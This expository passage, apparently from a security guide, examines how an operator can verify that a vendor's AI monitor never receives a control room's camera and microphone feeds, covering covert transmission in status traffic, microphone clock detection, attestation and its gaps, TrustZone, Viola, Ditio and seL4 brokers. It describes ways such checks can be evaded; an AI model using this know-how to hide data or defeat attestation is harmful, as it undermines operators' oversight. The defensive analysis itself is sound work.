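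Such small amounts of data fit easily into traffic that the operator expects. If the AI monitor sends its vendor a one-kilobyte status message every second, those messages together have room for more than 60 transcripts. The software could also wait and send a transcript of the whole meeting after the managers leave, which would take less than half a second at one megabit per second.

An operator can rule out transmission during the meeting only by cutting the connection or blocking all traffic on it, and then checking that the traffic count stays at zero. This check covers only that connection, so if a device has its own mobile or wireless link, the operator also needs to search for radio signals.

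### Detecting a live microphone from outside

Physical measurement avoids some of these problems because it examines the sensor and does not depend on what the AI does with the data. In *TickTock*, Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022) built a device that detects whether a laptop's microphone is on. The device doesn't need any software on the laptop, so malware that controls the laptop can't simply send it a false signal that the microphone is off.

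TickTock relies on the fact that the converter inside a digital microphone needs a clock signal, a steady series of electrical pulses. A microphone typically gets between one and five million pulses a second while recording, and enters sleep mode below 250,000. Most of the laptops tested supplied pulses at the recording rate only when something was using the microphone or, on many models, the loudspeaker. Cables and connectors leak the pulses as a weak radio signal, which a probe held against the case can pick up.

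The prototype consists of a probe, an amplifier, a $140 radio receiver and a small computer. Each laptop model needs a one-time set-up:

1. The tester scans the case around the microphone while it records, and again while it is off.
2. TickTock looks for a clock frequency that appears only while the microphone records.
3. The tester scans the case once more to find the place where this signal is clearest, which may be only a few square centimetres.

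After that, someone can put the probe in the same place on any laptop of that model. The clock signal also appears at multiples of its basic frequency. TickTock searches for at least three of these frequencies, because the basic one was missing from more than 60% of the successful readings. A reading takes about half a second.

### How well TickTock worked

TickTock detected the microphone's clock signal in 27 of 30 laptops, including every tested model from Lenovo, Dell, HP and Asus. The team took 17,550 readings on these 27 laptops with the microphone recording and another 17,550 with it off. TickTock correctly reported "on" in 99.6% of the readings taken while the microphone was recording, and gave no false alarms when it was off.

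All three failures were on Apple MacBooks. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the aluminium case and short cables weaken the signal. They tried ten more MacBooks with better equipment and found a distinctive frequency in only four, and none of those frequencies matched the usual microphone clocks. These failures matter in practice because a bug in the conferencing app Zoom once kept Mac microphones on after meetings had ended.

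TickTock did worse in several other conditions:

- On 20 of the 27 laptops, playing sound started the same clock, so TickTock reported a live microphone when only the loudspeaker was in use. Six models from 2019 or later did better on average.
- An older Linux audio driver kept the clock running all the time on two laptops, so TickTock could not tell on from off.
- Among 40 phones, tablets, webcams and smart speakers, it found a usable clock in 21. Some of the others had analogue microphones, which need no clock. Four of the eight smart speakers kept the clock running even when they weren't recording.

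A security officer could reduce the false alarms by silencing the laptop during the check. A more serious problem is that TickTock reports "off" if it finds any other clock frequency alongside the microphone's. Ramesh and colleagues chose this rule to avoid false alarms, but in a secure room a missed microphone is the worse mistake. A version for such rooms should report doubtful readings as "unknown", and somebody should then remove the laptop.

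TickTock also needs a known device within reach, so it can't find a recorder hidden in the room. It relies on the laptop's hardware being unaltered. Some microphones have a low-power mode with a slower clock for detecting wake words, so the set-up scan should include that mode.

Ramesh and colleagues hoped to extend the method to cameras and motion sensors. Cameras do give off usable signals, and in one experiment researchers used them to tell from five metres away whether a phone's camera was on. This would help in a room where every camera must be off, but not in the control room, where the guards' camera has to stay on.

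### Indicator lights

Most people check whether a camera is on by looking at its indicator light. How reliable the light is depends on what turns it on. If software controls the camera and the light with separate commands, anyone who controls the software may be able to start the camera and leave the light off. Ramesh and colleagues note that attackers have done this with some webcams.

A stronger design connects the camera's indicator light to the sensor's power supply, so any current that starts the camera also turns on the light, and software cannot override this. An inspector can confirm this by examining the circuit, without reading the camera's software.

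The light can still mislead people. If it burns out, the camera may keep working with no light showing, so somebody has to test the light regularly. A camera can also take a picture in a fraction of a second, so the circuit should keep the light on long enough for people to notice. A sensor that always has power needs a different solution, because its light would always be on.

Do and colleagues (2026) develop this idea by proposing controls whose state people can perceive. Under their proposal, a person switches the sensor on by a physical action, can see whether it is on, and doesn't have to remember to switch it off. They also recommend that a sensor and its indicator share a power source, and they describe three prototypes.

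Candid Mic is a wireless microphone in a case that opens like a clam shell. Light-sensitive cells power it through a visible wire at the hinge, and closing the case breaks the connection. A small display is magenta without power and turns green when power reaches it, so it needs no software to show the right colour. But the microphone doesn't switch itself off if somebody forgets to close the case.

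Smart Webcam Cover puts a film over the lens that is opaque until a current passes through it. The user presses a button to make the film clear, and a separate light detector makes it opaque again when the webcam's indicator light goes out. An attacker may be able to suppress the light, but doing so closes the cover. The third prototype is a contactless card that works only while its owner presses on it. The pressure pushes a coloured conductive liquid into a gap in the antenna.

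Do and colleagues tested Candid Mic with 16 people, Smart Webcam Cover with 20 and the contactless card with 17, and found that participants trusted each more than existing products. The studies measured whether people believed the sensor was off, not whether it was. For a secure site, the visible break in Candid Mic's power wire is better evidence that the microphone is off than the participants' confidence.

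The proposal covers only sensors that people own and operate. Do and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't aim to build trust in institutional surveillance, where people have no say over the sensors. An operator could use the same controls for a microphone in its own meeting room, but visitors would have to trust the operator about any other microphones.

### Which program is reading the sensor?

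A light or a clock signal shows that a sensor is active, but not who receives its data. TickTock counts a microphone as on even if the laptop immediately discards the sound. The table shows what a tester would observe in the control room if the microphone had a light and a detectable clock and the guards were recording its audio.

| Who receives the sound | Light | Clock signal | Planted sound |
|---|---|---|---|
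| Nobody | Off | Absent | No response |
| Guards' recorder | On | Present | No response |
| Recorder, and an AI that responds | On | Present | Response |
| Recorder, and an AI that reads silently | On | Present | No response |

The results are the same for the recorder alone as for the recorder and a silent AI. More sensitive equipment would not help, because the microphone behaves the same way in both cases.

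On-screen indicators can sometimes name the program that is using a microphone, but the operating system produces them, so the tester has to trust the operating system. They also show only programs on that computer, so an indicator that names the guards' recorder can't show where the recorder sends the sound.

A tester can learn more by stopping the permitted readers. Suppose the guards disconnect their recorder for a minute while a colleague watches the room. If the microphone's light and clock signal stay on, either another reader is using the microphone or the device never switches off. Testing the microphone with no readers, before anyone installs the AI monitor, shows which explanation is more likely. Some laptops complicate this test because a built-in vision chip takes over the camera when the last program closes it.

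If the light goes out, no other reader was keeping the microphone on during that minute. But the AI monitor may get its copy from the recorder, in which case disconnecting the recorder cuts off both. When the guards reconnect the recorder, the monitor could start receiving sound again without any change visible from outside. To find such a copy, somebody has to examine what the recorder and the AI monitor are running.

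## Can a device or vendor prove that the limit holds?

A tester observing from outside can't distinguish an AI monitor that never receives the control room's video from one that receives it but shows no sign of it. Verifying the limit therefore requires checking what software the monitor and the devices around it are running. A program can be written to misreport what it is, so the evidence has to come from something the program can't control. The usual solution is attestation, in which a device's hardware produces a signed report of the software the device is running.

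### Attestation step by step

Suppose the operator has reviewed version 7 of the AI monitor's software, which accepts video from five other rooms and rejects the control room's camera. Before the meeting, a computer that belongs to the operator, called the verifier, checks that the monitor is running this version:

1. When the monitor's computer starts, a small program built into the hardware computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it, until the chain includes the operating system and the AI software.
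2. A protected part of the chip keeps the running result, called the measurement. Software can add to the measurement but can't set it to a value of its choice.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the challenge together, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, and compares the measurement with the value for version 7.

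The measurement builds up like the hash chain that protects a log, so the final value depends on every piece and on their order. Without the challenge, a monitor running other software could send a report it had saved when it ran version 7.

Secure boot, a related protection, stops a device from starting software that its manufacturer hasn't signed, but it gives the operator no evidence of which software is running. Attestation provides that evidence, so the operator can decide which versions to accept.

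### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that version 7 started on a genuine chip, but not what somebody has plugged into the computer. If a technician connects the control room's camera to the input for the car park, version 7 will accept the video and the report will still be correct. The report may also come from a different machine of the same model, so the operator should record each chip's public key on the day of installation.

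*Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) proposes sensors that sign every reading with a key derived from physical irregularities in their chips. The AI monitor could use these signatures to identify the control room's camera even if its cable were mislabeled. But any later processing, such as blurring a face, invalidates the signature. Under the proposal, a device that processes data before sending it must therefore be secured as a whole, from the hardware to the applications.

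The attestation report also doesn't cover anything else that reads the camera's data, such as an AI chip inside the camera or the guards' recorder. Each needs its own attestation, and many cameras and recorders can't provide it.

Approved software may contain faults, and attestation would still confirm that a device is running it exactly as its maker released it. The software that protects secrets on phones has had such faults. *ReZone* (2022) surveys 80 published vulnerability reports for systems built on TrustZone, a security feature of Arm processors, and proposes splitting the protected software into compartments so that a fault in one doesn't expose the rest. It estimates that this would have limited the effects of about 87% of the reported flaws.

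AuDroid, the Android extension that controls sound channels, depends on similar assumptions. Petracca and colleagues assume that the phone started securely, runs code the vendor approved, and contains nothing malicious. Attestation can support the first two assumptions, but the third requires someone to examine the code.

Measurements at start-up also miss later changes. An intruder may alter the running program in memory without changing the stored measurement. Someone could also restart the monitor with different software at five past two and restore version 7 before three. Some security chips include a restart count in the signed report, so the operator should request one report just before the meeting and another just after, and compare the counts.

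The evidence is even weaker if someone has physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers showed that such a person could defeat attestation on then-current Intel and AMD processors, many of which are still in use in 2026.

### Checking visitors' devices

Brasser, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Regulating ARM TrustZone Devices in Restricted Spaces*, applied attestation to phones, watches and smart glasses that visitors bring into a sensitive building. A visitor with prescription smart glasses needs to wear them inside, but the host may want the camera off. The design lets the host switch off the camera and check that it stays off.

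TrustZone divides a device into two parts. The phone's operating system and apps run in the "normal world". A small amount of trusted software runs in the "secure world", which can read and change everything in the normal world, while the normal world can't touch it. At the door, the process works as follows:

1. The device and the host identify each other and agree on a session key, which the device keeps in its secure world.
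2. The host reads the memory of the phone's kernel, the core of its operating system, and searches it for malicious software.
3. The host replaces the driver for the camera, for example, with a dummy that only returns an error.
4. The secure world sends the host a token that lists every change.

The token has the form

*r*, *M*, MAC(*r*, *M*)

where *r* is a fresh challenge, *M* lists the changed memory addresses and their contents, and MAC is a checksum that nobody can compute without the session key. Later, the host sends a new challenge and compares the new *M* with the first one. If the visitor has put the old driver back, they differ.

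Brasser and colleagues switched off cameras, microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile data by changing or adding between 32 and 224 bytes for each. Apps that used them mostly showed an error message, a blank screen or an empty recording. A development board produced a token in less than 6 milliseconds, but computing the checksum for the 9.2 MB of memory that the host inspected at check-in took 54 seconds. That would be a long wait at a busy gate, though the team had not optimised the calculation.

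The evidence for phones is weaker than for the board. The manufacturer had locked the test phone's secure world, so the team made the changes through the ordinary operating system. The test therefore shows that the method can disable a phone's camera, but not that the secure world of a phone on sale at the time could have enforced the change.

A token describes the device only at the moment the secure world produces it. If the host requests one token a minute, at an unpredictable moment, and a visitor re-enables the camera for five seconds, the host has about a 1 in 12 chance of catching it. With a request every five seconds, at least one would fall within those five seconds, and the phone would spend only about 0.1% of its time answering.

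A restart also removes the host's changes. The design includes a sleep mode that preserves them, but a visitor can bypass it, for instance by removing the battery. The host then sees that the token is missing or wrong, but can't tell whether the visitor tampered with the device or the battery ran out. Brasser and colleagues don't cover unknown flaws in the phone's operating system, physical changes to its memory chips, or devices that visitors hide.

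A host that can rewrite the kernel of a visitor's phone could also install spying software, so the design sends each request to a vetting service that the visitor trusts. The prototype let the host read kernel memory but nothing else, and accepted only changes that disabled a device. But kernel memory can contain private data, such as recent network traffic, and the prototype did not filter it out.

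The next year, the paper on Ditio, a system for auditing sensors, argued that a vetting service could hardly anticipate every attack that access to kernel memory makes possible. It also objected that after a restart, the host knows nothing about what the visitor did with the camera. *SeCloak* (Lentz and colleagues, 2018) gave control to the phone's owner instead. It uses TrustZone to let a journalist, for example, switch off the parts of a phone that could reveal its location. Lentz and colleagues considered their trusted code small enough for formal proof but did not attempt one.

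### Tying the light to the sensor

An indicator light under software control can stay dark while the camera records. Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani (2016), in *Viola*, tried to prevent this without rewiring the device. Software switches a sensor on by writing to its registers, small storage locations inside the hardware. Viola intercepts these writes below the apps and checks each one against a rule such as

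microphone recording → light blinking

where the arrow means "only if". If an app tries to start the microphone while the light is off, Viola blocks the attempt and restarts the device. It also prevents software from turning off the light during a recording.

A developer writes the rule in a short, readable language, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The team used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the compiler preserves the rule's meaning. The proof assumes that the description of the sensor's registers is accurate. If the description lists the wrong register as the one that starts the microphone, the compiler will still translate the rule correctly, but the resulting check will be useless.

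The team tested Viola on two phones and a development board, with cameras, microphones, lights and vibrators. *Security Monitor for Mobile Devices* (Mirzamohammadi, 2020), a dissertation that covers Viola and Ditio, reports that a register write on one phone takes 8 microseconds with Viola and 2 without it. Viola intercepted only one write every 19.3 milliseconds while the camera was on, so the extra work took about 0.03% of the time and had no noticeable effect on the frame rate.

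Viola ran inside the kernel on both phones because neither supported a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system. An attacker who controlled the kernel could therefore have disabled Viola. It ran in a hypervisor only on the development board.

A later version makes the rule work in both directions, so the light can't blink unless the sensor is on. Mirzamohammadi wanted this because an attacker could otherwise trigger false warnings until people stopped noticing them. Starting either the light or the sensor alone would break the rule, so Viola holds the first command until the second arrives, then carries out both together. TrussLab, the research group behind the system, has published the code, but it runs on a now-discontinued Android distribution.

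Like other indicator lights, Viola's doesn't show which program is using the sensor. It also does little to reassure a host, who can't see the light on a phone in a visitor's pocket.

### Recording when a sensor was on

*Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) keeps a record of sensor activity that somebody else can check later. A recorder in the hypervisor logs every read or write to the chosen sensor's registers. The secure world then encrypts the log and adds a checksum before the ordinary operating system stores it.

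Ditio detects deleted entries by numbering the log files with a counter in the secure world. The first file must be number 1, and the last must record the end of logging, so a missing file leaves a gap. If somebody cuts the power, the next log shows the device starting without having shut down. A separate server supplies the correct time and holds the keys that open the logs.

An auditor can then ask whether the camera was on between two and three o'clock. Register values are hard to interpret, so the team wrote a tool that turns this question into a check of the log, and proved the translation correct. The hardware description for one phone's camera was only 13 lines long but took a few days to write. In a trial based on a confidential meeting, the team used the phone's camera during the forbidden period, and the tool detected it.

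Ditio had no noticeable effect on the camera's frame rate, but it increased the phone's power consumption by up to 17% when the camera was used heavily. The phone produced 16 kB of camera log a minute, or less than 1 MB for an hour's meeting. The full design ran only on a development board. The phone version put the recorder and its secret key in the ordinary operating system, which the auditor would have to trust.

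Mirzamohammadi and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the log. An owner can delete it or refuse to hand it over, and the host has to treat either as a violation. The log can't cover a second microphone that an attendee brings or adds to the phone's hardware. The auditor also has to trust the vendor, because only the vendor can install the recorder on most devices.

Ditio's log shows whether a sensor was operating but, unlike the gatekeeper's log of deliveries, not who received the data. It would suit the ceiling microphone, which nobody needs during the meeting. If the microphone had Ditio, an unbroken log with no command to start the microphone would be good evidence that it stayed off. The camera's log would show an hour of normal operation, but not whether the AI monitor received the camera's data.

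Two members of the Ditio team later worked on a version of the idea for buildings. *IoT Notary* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) sealed records of sensor data so that people could check whether a building had followed its published rules for collecting the data. Checking one person's data for a day took less than two seconds. By 2021 the system was part of a location service at the University of California, Irvine, where Panwar and colleagues tested it on Wi-Fi connection data. A building is closer to an operator's situation than a phone is, though Wi-Fi connection records are much simpler than video.

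### When the AI runs on the vendor's servers

The vendor runs part of the AI monitor in its own data centre, where the operator can't inspect the machines. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-known attempt to let customers check such a service. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

Apple records the measurement of each software release in a public log that it can't alter without detection. Before sending a request, the customer's device asks the servers for attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it. Apple designed the servers to delete the data after answering and to give Apple staff no way to look inside a running server.

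Apple also publishes the software images and the source code for some components, so researchers can compare the images with the log, run them on a Mac, and look for code that stores requests or sends them elsewhere. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after adding it to the log, so a customer may use a release before outsiders have examined it.

An ordinary customer can't do this research but benefits if others do, because Apple would risk being caught if it added a hidden copy. The customer still relies on Apple for nearly everything else. Apple designed the servers' chips, runs the data centres and makes the phone that performs the check. An operator should run the check on its own computer.

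The operator could ask the AI monitor's vendor for the same arrangement. The measurement should cover the AI model and the settings as well as the program. But a hash only identifies a model. Reviewers can't tell how a model will behave by reading its parameters, the way they can tell where a program sends data by reading its code.

Even perfect attestation could show only that the vendor's servers delete video after processing it, but the managers want the AI monitor not to receive the video at all. An attested server is most useful for feeds the operator has decided to share.

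### Two sides that don't trust each other

Inspectors who verify nuclear disarmament have a harder version of this problem. They may need to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would show this also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The United Kingdom and Norway jointly developed one.

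The host country has to know that the unit stores nothing and transmits only the light. The inspectors need to know that the unit is genuine, because a dishonest host could supply one that always shows green. Each side would therefore like to build the unit itself and has reason to reject one built by the other. The host also can't let the inspectors take the unit away after it has measured a warhead, because its memory might contain secrets.

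One remedy is to make several identical copies and choose among them at random before the measurement. Suppose the inspectors pick one of ten copies to use and take five of the others home to dismantle. If the host has altered one copy, the chance that the inspectors use it is 10%, and the chance that they dismantle it is 50%. Altering more copies doesn't help the host. If it alters two, the chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and dismantle only unaltered ones is 20% × 4/9, or about 9%.

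Simple parts make a device easier to inspect. A team at Princeton built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned a hidden function for warhead inspections decades later. A modern AI processor has billions of transistors, so nobody could examine one in the same way.

In the control room, the two demands look like this:

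| Demand | Nuclear inspection | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra gets out | The host checks that the unit reveals only the light | The operator checks that the monitor sends only agreed alerts |
| The instrument is genuine | The inspectors check that the unit really measures | The vendor checks that nobody has altered or copied its model, and the operator checks that the delivered software is the version it reviewed |

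The comparison isn't exact, because the operator needs both assurances. Like the host, it has the secrets, but like the inspectors, it also receives equipment from a company whose work it can't fully see. It can use random selection too, by buying several units and dismantling some chosen at random. That could reveal an extra radio, but not a change made by a later update.

A vendor that wants to protect its model may encrypt the software and refuse inspection, and then the operator can't check what leaves the unit. A reviewer whom both sides trust could examine the software in private and publish the measurement of the approved version. Ditio handles its keys similarly. The host of a meeting may run the server that opens the logs, but if the attendees don't trust the host, both sides can choose a third party to run it.

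A simpler answer is for the operator to put its own filter between the AI monitor and the outside world. The filter would pass only a fixed set of alerts at a fixed rate, like the light on the information barrier. The vendor could then keep its model secret without the operator having to trust it.

### Proving that software keeps data apart

That filter, or the broker in front of the AI monitor, also runs software that the operator needs some reason to trust. Tests can't prove that the broker never passes the camera's video to the monitor, but a mathematical proof can if its assumptions are true.

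The best-known example is seL4, a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines of code that isolates programs running on the same computer. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires. In 2013 they added a proof that data can pass from one program to another only where the configuration allows it (a form of noninterference). A computer checked every step of both proofs.

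A broker built on seL4 could run the guards' stream and the AI monitor's stream in separate compartments. Even if an intruder took over the program that serves the monitor, the kernel would stop it from reading the guards' video. But the guarantee depends on several things outside the proof:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the control room |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as documented | A faulty or altered chip ignores the boundary between compartments |
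| The start-up code sets up the compartments correctly | A mistake gives the monitor's compartment access to the camera |
| No device can write to memory on its own, unless the system confines it | A network card copies frames from one compartment to the other |
| Timing reveals nothing important | The monitor's program infers activity from delays in the processor |
| The operator has chosen the right rules | The rules let the alert log reach the monitor |

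The last assumption causes the most trouble in practice. The proofs show that the kernel enforces its configuration, so if the configuration allows a path, the kernel will keep that path open. The proofs also cover only particular versions of the kernel on particular processors, and they don't show that the programs inside the compartments are correct.

Under these conditions, seL4 is a good foundation for a small broker but a poor one for the AI monitor itself. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large AI model or the software that runs it. The operator can instead prove only the separation, so that the limit does not depend on how the AI system behaves. This is why Anderson required a gatekeeper to be small enough to analyse.

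### Why every update reopens the question

When the vendor replaces version 7 with version 8, the measurement changes completely, even if the vendor altered only one letter. The verifier can detect that this isn't the approved version but can't determine whether the change is harmless, so somebody has to review the new version before the operator adds it to the approved list. Warden and colleagues point out that an update could even carry an attack from inside the company that supplies it.

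A small change to the code can require a lot of work to repair the proof. One early addition to seL4 made up less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work because the addition affected so many other parts. Small changes that affect little else take much less time.

Good design can reduce the work. Viola's developers proved their compiler correct once, so a new rule doesn't need a new proof. A new camera chip does need a new description of its registers. The Ditio team kept its trusted code small partly because the hypervisor and the secure world are hard to update.

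A ban on updates would avoid repeated reviews, but an AI vendor is unlikely to accept it. If the vendor releases an update every two weeks and each one takes a reviewer a week to check, the reviews take up half of that person's year. The operator can save time by enforcing the limit in a separate broker that rarely changes. A new version of the AI monitor then needs a much lighter review, because the broker blocks the control room's camera feed whatever the monitor does.

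Delaying an update is also risky, because some updates repair faults that intruders already know about. The operator should remove a faulty version from the approved list as soon as a reviewed replacement is ready. Otherwise, somebody could reinstall the old version and still get a valid report.

The operator can forbid updates after the last review until the managers have left their meeting. If an urgent security fix arrives that morning and nobody can review it by two o'clock, the operator can disconnect the AI monitor and have a guard watch for smoke.
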